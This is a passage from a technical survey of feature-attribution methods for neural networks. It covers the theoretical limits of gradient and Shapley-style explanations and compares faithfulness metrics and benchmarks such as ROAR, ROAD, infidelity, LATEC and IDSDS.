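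n ≤ c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

inputs are too few, where c₀ and c₁ are constants. For any auditing procedure, there are then a classifier and a set of explanations for which the estimate misses the tolerated range with a probability of at least one third. The tolerances must be below 1/48. The required sample therefore grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. A second theorem gives a procedure that succeeds with a sample proportional to 1/λ, apart from logarithmic factors, so the first bound is close to the best possible.

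This is because an auditor can test an explanation only on other inputs in its region. If the region contains one in a million inputs, a sample of a million provides about one test. The proof must also rule out combining weak evidence from many regions. To do this, it draws the classifier at random in a way that makes a few points in a region uninformative about how often the explanations are wrong.

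The regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres of almost equal size, and the classifier gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For an input on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball is either wrong on at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, the covered share is less than one input in a billion.

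Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg built this dataset to make the point. They believe explanations of images are just as local, but they base this on how published saliency maps look, not on measurements. Regions may be much larger for tabular data with few features. Their framework covers gradient methods but not Shapley values, which have no clear region or local classifier.

The theorem doesn't limit an auditor who can run the model, because that auditor can draw inputs inside a region and compare the model's outputs with the explanation's. About 740 independent runs are enough to estimate one explanation's error to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is. The inputs must resemble real data in that region, or the auditor won't be measuring the explanation's error on real data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise see a third party with more access to the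 model as the only way forward.

### Are trained networks simple enough to escape?

One reply is that the theorems concern functions that do not occur in practice, such as a straight line with a 10,000-radian wave added to it.

This reply misses part of the argument by Günther and colleagues, whose result depends on what the user knows about the model. Even if a network's gradient changes slowly, a user who has no evidence of this cannot safely apply the gradient to other inputs. The reply works only if someone establishes a limit on how quickly the gradient changes and tells the user. For some trained networks, that limit would be too high to help. Dombrowski and colleagues altered photographs to produce almost any explanation they chose while barely changing the network's output, which requires gradients that change very quickly. Networks trained for low curvature are more likely to have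 a useful limit.

The reply does little to weaken Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. The theorem covers whole classes of models, but a function that rises and then falls is enough to cause the confusion in the table. A network that predicts medical risk could easily learn a similar function, since both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also reports experiments on trained networks, where complete and linear methods could do little better than guessing.

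*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that Bilodeau and colleagues assume complex functions with many linear pieces. Its own theorems show that ordinary attributions, which give each feature one score, fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Scoring groups of features instead avoids the problem.

The no free lunch theorem applies to any nonlinear network, trained or not, but training can change the size of d. If a network is almost linear over the whole input space, as the life expectancy and credit networks may have been, the guaranteed error is too small to matter.

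The auditing theorem holds for any ordinary data distribution, but it assumes a classifier and explanations chosen to defeat the auditor. An honest company with a simple model might be easier to check, but the auditor cannot assume this, because audits are meant to protect people from companies that may not be honest.

### Are the failures only worst cases?

The no free lunch theorem is a worst-case result because it concerns the largest error in the new neighbourhood. A network with one narrow spike far from the data would have a large d, even if a linear explanation were accurate almost everywhere else. The theorem gives no reason for concern to a user who cares about average error.

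By contrast, when Günther and colleagues call gradients fully uninformative for a class of functions, they mean for every function in the class and almost every input. But they count a function as ruled out only if it is certain not to be the model. If a user thinks a credit model is very unlikely to have a spike exactly at one applicant's data, a steep slope for income is good evidence, though not proof, that a moderate rise in income would affect the model's output. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work. Until that work is done, their theorem is a strong argument against treating a gradient as a guarantee, but a weak one against using it as a clue when looking for faults in a model.

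A rule meets the standard in Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem only if it works for every model in the class, so a rule could fail and still be right for most models. They address this with another result about average performance and with experiments. How often a rule works therefore depends on the models and the task. A user would have to measure this by running the model, which may make the attribution unnecessary.

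The worst case is a fair standard for the auditor if the company can choose its explanations after learning how the audit works. It is too strict for a researcher who wants to know how accurate an ordinary method is on an ordinary network and can normally run the network anyway.

### Can a stability bound rescue the gradient?

As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose reporting the gradient together with a radius r and a number δ, such that within a distance r of the input, the gradient changes by at most δ per unit of distance. They prove that such an explanation is informative even if the user knows only that the model's gradient is continuous and bounded.

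For example, suppose the slope is 2, r is 0.5 and δ is 4. The linear approximation predicts that a step of 0.5 raises the output by 1. The error is at most 4 × 0.5²/2 = 0.5, so the true rise is between 0.5 and 1.5. For the wavy function, δ would be 1,000,000. For a step of 0.1, the predicted rise would be 10.1, with an error of up to 5,000, so the user would know that the slope of 101 is no use for a step of that size.

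This answers the theorem about gradients if the bound is true. Random sampling can miss the fastest change, and a bound calculated from the network's weights may be too loose to be useful. In ReLU networks, the gradient also jumps at the borders between linear regions, and no finite δ covers a jump. The radius then has to stop at the nearest border where the gradient changes, which can be extremely close to the input. For such networks, reporting the largest change in the gradient anywhere within r would be more practical. If that change is at most c, the error after a step of length r is at most cr.

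A stability bound also makes the no free lunch theorem harmless, because it gives the radius within which the explanation is meant to hold. The large error that the theorem guarantees can then lie outside that radius.

Adding a bound doesn't get Integrated Gradients or SHAP around the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. Near x = 1, the attributions for the two functions in their table change equally fast in opposite directions, so both would come with the same bound and the user still couldn't tell them apart. A gradient with a bound could answer the question for changes within r, but the user would have to switch methods.

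The bound also doesn't help an auditor who sees only a random sample, because a company that can invent an explanation can also invent r and δ. To catch a false bound, the auditor needs inputs close enough together to compare, and these are as rare as before. For the bound to help, the company would have to let someone check it on the model itself.

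## How can an explanation be scored when the right answer is unknown?

Nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary neural network, and people can rarely tell whether an attribution map is right by looking at it. If a network labels a photograph "bird" and the map highlights the sky, the map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network relies on the sky. Researchers have devised many indirect tests. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications on such tests and sorted the tests into 41 groups. They found no agreed standard and warn that a faithful explanation need not look plausible to people.

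### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test measures faithfulness in four steps:

1. Rank the features by their attributions.
2. Set the top-ranked feature to its baseline and run the network again.
3. Do the same with the next feature, and continue until every feature is at its baseline.
4. Add up the outputs from all the steps.

In the deletion test, a lower total is better because the output should fall quickly if the top-ranked features matter most. The insertion test starts with every feature at its baseline and restores the top-ranked features first, so a higher total is better. Both tests use only the order of the features, not the sizes of their attributions.

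Interactions between features can make the two tests disagree. The function 2x₁x₂ + x₃ outputs 3 when all three features equal 1. If removed features are set to 0, removing x₁ lowers the output by 2 and removing x₃ lowers it by 1, so x₁ seems more important. But keeping only x₁ gives an output of 0 and keeping only x₃ gives 1, which makes x₃ seem more important.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study one-step versions of these tests. Comprehensiveness is the fall in output after removing a chosen set of features, and sufficiency is the fall after removing all the others. They show that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, choosing a test means choosing how to interpret the explanation, for example as a claim that the network needs these features or as a claim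 that these features are enough. They use the example of US lenders, who must tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing credit, to show that an explanation's purpose can settle some of the choices in a test but leaves others open.

### The same attribution can win or lose

The baseline can determine the result of a deletion test even for a linear model. For example, the function f = 2a + b outputs 5 at a = 1, b = 3.

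| Baseline for (a, b) | Outputs if a goes first | Outputs if b goes first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5, 3, 0 | 5, 2, 0 | b first |
| (0, 2.5) | 5, 3, 2.5 | 5, 4.5, 2.5 | a first |

The plain gradient is (2, 1), which ranks a first, while Gradient × Input with a zero baseline gives (2, 3), which ranks b first. Gradient × Input scores better when the deletion test uses the baseline (0, 0), because b then contributes 3 and a contributes 2. The plain gradient scores better when the test uses (0, 2.5), because b then contributes only 0.5. Neither attribution contains an error. A deletion test can therefore give a correct contribution a bad score just because the test and the explanation use different baselines.

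Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version for linear models. With a zero baseline, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion give the best order. For a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of setting it to zero, they conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which rank features by weight alone, give the best order. This second proof has a sign error, because the noise raises each feature by 0.5 on average, so starting with the largest positive weight raises the output fastest and gives the worst deletion score. Ranking by weight would be best if the noise lowered the features. Even with this correction, the best ranking differs between setting features to zero and adding noise, as in the experiment by Han and colleagues.

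They then measured the effect on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods, across 2,000 ImageNet images and 11 baselines. The baselines included random noise, a constant colour, local averages and images that kept only some of the original's spatial frequencies. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly between baselines, and results for a vision transformer were similarly unstable.

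The insertion ranking was much steadier for the ResNet-50, but this is weak evidence for the ranking. The test starts with an image that contains only the baseline, so about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the network's training data. A method may therefore score well by choosing pixels that quickly make the image resemble the training data.

A good baseline would remove information without producing a strange image. The existing baselines that removed more information also produced stranger images. Filling the gap with realistic background does not solve the problem. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a program that fills in missing background would put snow back, and the network would still have its evidence.

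For each network, Picard and colleagues instead compute an image that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. This baseline balanced the two aims better than the others did. Other baselines are still appropriate for other questions, such as how a photograph compares with a black image.

### Removing features and retraining

When deleting part of an image lowers a network's output, the cause may be lost information or how different the altered image is from the training images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how much this difference matters by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so the altered images still contained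 most of the information needed to classify them.

Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore adds a training step:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, where a lower accuracy means a better score for the attribution method.

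Hooker and colleagues tested a bad ranking on artificial data. Only 4 of the 16 features carried information about the label, and they ranked these four last. Accuracy still fell quickly when they deleted features without retraining the model, as though the ranking were good. When they retrained it, accuracy did not fall until the 12 useless features had been removed, showing that the ranking was bad.

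They then applied ROAR to three sets of photographs. Removing the pixels ranked highest by the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or ordinary SmoothGrad lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the slopes before averaging them over the noisy copies, and VarGrad uses the variance of the slopes.

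It is hard to judge faithfulness from these results because the retrained network is not the one that the maps explain. Suppose feature b is always an exact copy of feature a, and the original network uses only a. A correct attribution ranks a first, but when a is removed, the retrained network can use b instead and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then give the correct attribution the same score as one that picked a useless feature. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest removing several different shares of the features, since accuracy should drop sharply once every copy is gone. ROAR measures how much information about the label is lost with the removed pixels, which depends on the data as much as on the network.

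Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so the test replaces that area with a plain colour. The retrained network can then read the answer from the position of the plain patch and keep its high accuracy, which gives the good map a bad score. Rong and colleagues separate the effects with an identity from information theory:

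class information in the altered image = information in the remaining pixels, given the patch's shape + information in the shape − the part of the shape's information that the altered image hides

With a plain patch, the last term is zero because the patch's shape is fully visible. ROAD (RemOve And Debias) hides the shape by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This made the rankings more consistent between tests that remove the most important pixels first and tests that remove the least important first. It also made retraining largely unnecessary, cutting computation by up to 99%. Without retraining, ROAD tests the network that the user wants explained, so it comes closer than ROAR to measuring faithfulness.

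ROAR and ROAD may still favour maps that mark large connected areas for removal. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps without using the network or the image, so the blurring could not add information about the network. Yet Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

This alone does not show that the benchmarks are wrong, because blurring can bring out a pattern already present in a noisy map, and the blurred map may then rank the pixels better. Comparing two random maps gives stronger evidence. When half of each bird photograph was removed, ROAR accuracy was 71% for scattered random pixels but 28% for one random rectangle. Neither choice depends on the network, yet the rectangle scores as a far better explanation. The advantage of removing one connected region may also partly explain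 why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored well, since they tended to remove whole objects.

Song and colleagues also prove that a map's score can improve when the map loses all its information about the network. In their example, the label equals the first of two coin flips. Suppose the map for one network ranks the first flip on top, and the map for another network ranks the second on top. Removing the top-ranked flip and retraining gives accuracies of 50% and 100%. Replacing both maps with one that always ranks the first flip on top lowers the second accuracy to 50%, which improves the score even though the new map doesn't depend on the network.

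### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a score that uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be the attributions and I = (I₁, I₂, …) a random change that the test subtracts from the input. Then

infidelity = average of [φ₁I₁ + φ₂I₂ + … − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

The first part is the fall in output that the attributions predict, and the part in round brackets is the true fall. Infidelity therefore measures numerical accuracy over the neighbourhood that the distribution of I defines.

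For f = 2a + b, the slopes (2, 1) have zero infidelity for any changes. The contributions (2, 3) do not, because when b changes from 3 to 0, they predict a fall of 3 × 3 = 9, but f falls by only 3. The units don't match because infidelity multiplies each attribution by the size of the change, so a contribution must first be divided by the feature's distance from its baseline. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing slopes and contributions separately.

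They also prove that the choice of changes determines which explanation is best, much as Han and colleagues later showed for neighbourhoods. For example, the plain gradient is best for tiny changes to one feature at a time, while Occlusion's scores, each divided by the feature's value, are best when one feature at a time is set to zero. An infidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the changes used to compute it.

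Infidelity also takes many runs of the network, because it averages over random changes to the input. In tests on skin images, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (*The Directed Prediction Change*, 2025) found that with few changes per image, the random error was too large to tell the explanation methods apart reliably. They used 640 changes per image and looked for an alternative, based on deletion, that needs less computation.

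Ordinary deletion was unsuitable for judging slopes. On linear models, it rated the plain gradient about as low as random numbers, although the gradient gives the exact slopes. Each feature averaged zero in the data, and the baseline was also zero, so deleting a feature could raise or lower its value. For example, *f* = 2*a* + *b* outputs 1 at *a* = −1, *b* = 3. Deleting *a* sets it to 0, which raises the output to 3. This rise counts against an explanation that ranks *a* first, even though the slope of 2 predicts it exactly.

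Their measure, Directed Prediction Change (DPC), uses the same deletions but counts a change in the output in the explanation's favour if it goes in the direction predicted by the attribution's sign. DPC uses no random sampling and needed 40 runs per image instead of 640. Its average running time was 8.3 times shorter than infidelity's, and its median 9.9 times shorter.

Iselborn and colleagues compared DPC and infidelity on credit records and skin images. They used a linear model and a neural network for each dataset, and 4,744 settings of the explanation methods. Higher DPC is better and lower infidelity is better, so a negative correlation means the measures agree. Excluding LIME, they agreed moderately, with rank correlations from −0.42 to −0.71. For LIME alone, the correlations were −0.83 and −0.07 on the two linear models, and +0.70 and −0.64 on the two networks. The +0.70 was on the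 credit network, where the measures ranked LIME's settings in largely opposite orders. Iselborn and colleagues attribute this to a few outliers and the very narrow range of infidelity scores, but the result makes it hard to treat DPC as a general replacement.

DPC also corrects for the direction of a change but not its size. At a = 1, b = 3, deleting b changes the output by 3 and deleting a changes it by 2, so DPC scores a ranking higher if it puts b first, even though a has the steeper slope. Iselborn and colleagues found DPC less accurate on images, where one step deletes many pixels whose changes may have different directions.

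### Randomising the network's weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps do. They replaced the weights of the last layer with random values, then those of the layer before it, and so on down to the first, comparing the new map with the original after each replacement. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

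The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's, failed for the same reason. The maps from both failed methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines in an image without using a trained network. This helps explain why people can find such maps convincing.

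When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs in Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input maps, the maps still resembled the originals after several blocks of layers had been randomised. When they kept the signs, however, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply by the input, so the shape of a white digit on a black background remains visible whatever the slopes are. A user who looks only at the map's brightness could mistake an explanation of a random network for a real one.

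In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained one network on correct labels and another on shuffled labels, until the second had memorised more than 95% of its training examples. Plain gradient maps differed substantially between the two networks, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a digit in the second network, which had learned nothing useful about digits.

These tests check whether the attribution depends on the network at all, which is a minimum requirement for faithfulness. They do not measure any of the three kinds of reliability. A method that used the weights only to generate random numbers would pass, though its attributions would be worthless.

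Failing the weight-randomisation test can also be misleading. If a photograph has one obvious object, the trained network and the random one may both respond most strongly to it, which would make their maps similar. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered, and their maps differed visibly from those for a random network. The paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other. At the least, failing on one set of images does not prove that a method ignores the network in general.

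### Tasks with a known answer

Researchers can also build a task in which they know what determines the label. XAI-TRIS is a benchmark of small images of Tetris-like block shapes partly hidden by random noise. The label depends on the shapes, so the correct answer is the pixels they cover. One score measures how far the importance assigned by an explanation would have to move to match those pixels. Another measures the share of importance that falls outside them. It does not penalize missed pixels, because a network may need only part of a shape.

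Such a test measures faithfulness only if the network relies on the planted pixels and nothing else. High accuracy shows that the network has solved the task, but not which pixels it used. If it relied on a shortcut in the background, a faithful map would highlight the shortcut and get a bad score.

On real images, an expert's outline of the relevant area is often used in place of the known answer. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared maps with outlines of skin lesions in 500 images. A pixel counts as highlighted if its value in the map is above a threshold. The score is the overlap, meaning the area in both the highlighted region and the outline divided by the area in either. The table shows four of the seven methods. XRAI combines the results of Integrated Gradients over regions of the image.

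| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

LIME moves from fourth place to second and then to first as the threshold rises, although its score never changes. The paper's statement that the threshold can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points refers to a relative difference between scores, not a change in rank. That difference is for plain Integrated Gradients, which ranked last of the seven methods at all three thresholds.

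Aksoy proposes adding up the overlap across thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. XRAI ranks first on this score and LIME second. This avoids picking one threshold, but the result still depends on how the map is scaled. Each map is scaled to run from 0 to 1, so one extremely bright pixel can push all the others below most thresholds.

This comparison, like the localisation test of Simonyan and colleagues, shows whether a map falls on the object but not whether the network used the object. The network in this study missed 40% of the melanomas, so it may not always have relied on the lesion.

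### Suppressor variables

Even a network that solves a task perfectly may have good reason to use a feature that says nothing about the outcome. Suppose one sensor records a signal s plus some noise d, and a second sensor records only the noise:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so both sensors look equally important, yet the second reading contains no information about s. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress the noise in another feature.

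The model is linear, so its gradient has no approximation error and is the same at every input. The gradient is also faithful, because raising x₂ alone by 1 lowers the output by 1. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the second sensor breaks needs that weight of −1. But a doctor who uses a model of brain activity to find the source of a patient's epilepsy could be misled, because a map of the weights may highlight a healthy region that the model uses only to cancel noise.

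An existing remedy for linear models, the Pattern method, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In this example the output is s. If s and d are independent, its covariance with x₁ is the variance of s, and its covariance with x₂ is zero. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend this to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal:

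1. Compute a local linear explanation with LIME, KernelSHAP or the gradient.
2. Give each training example a weight that is larger the closer it is to the input.
3. Apply the linear explanation to each example to get its predicted output.
4. Measure how strongly each feature varies with that predicted output, and report the results as the attribution.

Their example has three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label indicates whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), in which x₃ is a suppressor that only removes the noise d. At (1, 2, 0), the exact gradient of this product is (2, 1, −1), so the slope for x₃ is as large in magnitude as the slope for x₂.

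Gjølbye and colleagues derive an attribution of exactly zero for x₃ at any neighbourhood width, but their derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, which change when nearby examples are given more weight. If s₁, s₂ and d are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a very wide neighbourhood gives attributions in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0. A Gaussian neighbourhood with a standard deviation of 1 gives 11 : 7 : −2, and as the neighbourhood shrinks, the ratio approaches that of the gradient. PatternLocal can therefore identify a suppressor only if the neighbourhood extends beyond the input's immediate surroundings.

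In experiments on XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods when the label depended on the combination of two shapes, and in most tests with shapes that moved and rotated. When the moving shapes appeared in smoothed noise, which creates suppressor pixels, it beat the other explanation methods but did no better than simple edge detectors, and sometimes did worse. The shapes' sharp outlines are easy for an edge detector to find. In two example brain scans with artificial lesions, where the edges were less clear, the edge detectors failed and PatternLocal matched the lesions better than LIME did.

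Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings so that its maps matched the known answers as closely as possible on a separate set of images. Someone with real data has no such answers, so PatternLocal may perform worse in practice. It also needs training examples similar to the input, and images in which a given position means roughly the same thing from one image to the next, as in standardised medical scans.

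## Do benchmarks find one best method?

A test with a known answer can show which method does best on one task. Benchmark studies check whether the same method remains the best when the data, the network or the metric changes, and so far no method has. The choice of method still matters, because the gap between the best and worst methods in a single setting is often large.

### How often do explanations disagree?

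For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. When comparing explanations, the data scientists looked mainly at the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared directly.

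Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement between six methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. One network used seven features of each criminal defendant to predict the risk score given by COMPAS, a commercial program. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the features were negatively correlated on several individual predictions. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair did not agree well with those in the other. Han and colleagues later found the same division between methods that measure slopes and methods that measure contributions, so much of the disagreement comes from measuring different quantities.

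On news articles, LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273 and KernelSHAP's was 0.113. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. The correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 when they ranked a few large regions, but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when they ranked individual pixels. Other pairs of gradient methods also agreed poorly on pixels, so the difference between slopes and contributions cannot explain all of the disagreement.

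*Order in the Court* (2021) compared LIME, attention weights and four other methods on language tasks, and found that in most cases none of them agreed. It concludes that rank correlation between methods does not measure their quality. Two methods can agree because they share a fault, or disagree because only one is faulty, so measuring their agreement does not show which explanation is wrong.

People who have to choose a method often rely on reputation. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of strongly disagreeing explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was in the pair, but Gradient × Input only 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements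 at work, only two proposed settling them with a measure such as faithfulness.

### Do different metrics pick the same winner?

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark of 17 methods and 20 metrics. Eleven metrics measure faithfulness, six measure the stability of explanations (which the paper calls robustness) and three measure complexity, meaning how concise an explanation is. The data are images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which describe an object by points on its surface. Each kind of data has three datasets and three networks, though some methods do not apply to every network or to point clouds. In total, the benchmark covers 7,560 combinations of dataset, network, method and metric.

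The metrics use different units, so LATEC compares ranks instead of scores:

1. For each metric, take a method's median score on every combination of dataset and network.
2. Average these medians and rank the methods.
3. For each criterion, report the mean, median and standard deviation of a method's ranks across the metrics.

A large standard deviation means that the method's rank varies widely between metrics. For example, three faithfulness metrics ranked LRP Attention, which combines relevance propagation with attention weights, first of 17 methods on images, while three others ranked it 16th or 17th. A study that used only one of these metrics could have concluded that LRP Attention was the best method or one of the worst.

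Klein and colleagues also tested whether a method's ranks varied less across metrics than random ranks would. On images, averaged over the three criteria, Occlusion, Gradient × Input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a method related to Grad-CAM) passed this test in only about 27% of cases. Random ranks would pass about 10% of the time. KernelSHAP's ranks were similar across metrics in a large majority of cases, but its ranks for faithfulness were low, with a median of 15 out of 17.

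Klein and colleagues recommend first trying Expected Gradients (also known as GradientSHAP), which resembles Integrated Gradients but averages over many baselines drawn from the data. They write that it consistently ranks among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness. On images it did well, with an average faithfulness rank just under 6, although DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several baselines, was slightly ahead at about 5. On point clouds Expected Gradients was in the middle. The table gives average ranks among the 14 methods tested there, where a random order would average 7.5.

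| Method | Faithfulness on point clouds | Stability on point clouds |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.2 | 13.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Expected Gradients | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| LRP Attention | 8.9 | 2.8 |

LIME had the best average rank for faithfulness but the worst for stability. LRP Attention had the best average rank for stability and the second worst for faithfulness, but it was scored only on transformers, while most other methods were scored on all three networks.

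Even the strong stability of Expected Gradients on images depends on the choice of metrics. It came first on three of the six, but all three are versions of one measure, which divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input, the output or the network's internal activations. Averaging the six ranks therefore counts this measure three times. On Max-Sensitivity, Expected Gradients came seventh and Integrated Gradients came first. The FASS benchmark, described earlier, used other measures and rated GradientSHAP slightly less stable than Integrated Gradients.

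Expected Gradients ranked last of 17 methods on complexity for images. Klein and colleagues advise caution here, because all three complexity metrics treat each pixel separately and reward maps that highlight very few pixels. A single solid patch can therefore count as more complex than a few scattered dots, although a person would probably find the patch easier to read.

They conclude that no method ranks high on every criterion and every kind of data. But within one kind of data, the rankings were usually similar across datasets and networks. The main exceptions were LRP and the Grad-CAM family, whose ranks depended more on the network.

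Klein and colleagues also used LATEC to test SmoothGrad as an addition to other methods. It made the maps less complex but did not substantially improve faithfulness or stability. Klein and colleagues contrast this with the ROAR results of Hooker and colleagues, but the large gains in ROAR came from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, not ordinary SmoothGrad.

### How closely do attributions match the effects of deletion?

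Because LATEC reports only ranks, it cannot show whether the top method is good or merely less bad than the rest. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, compared 23 methods using a score with a fixed scale, the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS):

1. Train the network a little further on images, half of which have one random patch set to zero.
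2. Divide a test image into 16 patches.
3. Delete each patch in turn, restoring the others, and record how far the logit of the correct class falls.
4. Add up the attributions within each patch.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls, and average it over the test images.

The extra training makes images with a missing patch familiar to the network. The missing patch's position is random, so it contains no information about the class. This avoids the leak that Rong and colleagues found in ROAR. Unlike ROAR, IDSDS also uses the same network for every method. After the extra training, a ResNet-50's accuracy on intact photographs rose only slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%. On images without their most important patch, it rose from 41.9% to 54.0%.

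The table compares IDSDS with three other tests. The second column leaves out the extra training. The third deletes patches cumulatively, in the order of their attributions. The last uses FunnyBirds, a 2023 benchmark that removes parts of artificial birds one at a time. Higher is better in every column, but scores can't be compared across columns.

| Method | IDSDS | Without extra training | Cumulative deletion | FunnyBirds |
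|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.562 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 | 0.555 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 | 0.587 |
| The same, absolute values | 0.111 | 0.174 | 0.264 | 0.523 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 0.545 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.224 | 0.479 |

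The best method for an ordinary ResNet-50 reached a rank correlation of 0.255 with the measured effects. With 64 smaller patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06. These scores are low for anyone who wants to know which part of a photograph would hurt the prediction most if removed. That person could instead run the network 17 times, once on the whole image and once without each of the 16 larger patches. Occlusion with these patches would score a perfect 1, because it computes what the test measures. A low IDSDS is weak evidence of how well a gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change.

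Two networks designed to be easier to explain did better, with B-cos scoring 0.314 and BagNet-33 scoring 0.797. BagNet-33 classifies an image by combining evidence from windows 33 pixels wide, so distant parts of the image interact little. A test that deletes one patch at a time suits such a network particularly well. BagNet-33's accuracy after the extra training was 68.4%, about 8.5 percentage points below the ResNet-50's.

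The table also helps explain an old disagreement about whether attributions should keep their signs. Earlier studies had found that absolute values give better maps. Absolute values also score better under cumulative deletion, but signed values score better on IDSDS. The usual cumulative test uses the map computed for the intact image to predict the effect of deletions, even when most of the image is gone. When Hesse and colleagues instead recomputed the attributions after each deletion, the signed versions of Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input became the best methods on the cumulative test as well. They suggest that the size of an attribution matters more after large changes and its sign matters more after small ones.

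The choice of deletion baseline hardly affected the IDSDS ranking. Replacing zeros with random noise or a blurred image gave rankings that had rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the original. By contrast, the deletion rankings of Picard and colleagues were unstable. The difference could arise because IDSDS trains the network on the same baseline it uses in testing, or because it deletes only one patch at a time.

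### The network matters as much as the method

Hesse and colleagues also tested the methods on different networks. Most methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Making a ResNet deeper or wider lowered most scores. Removing batch normalisation raised the score of every method tested, and removing the remaining bias terms raised almost all of them further. The improvement from removing the bias terms fits the earlier finding that the products of slope and input sum exactly to the output in a ReLU network without biases.

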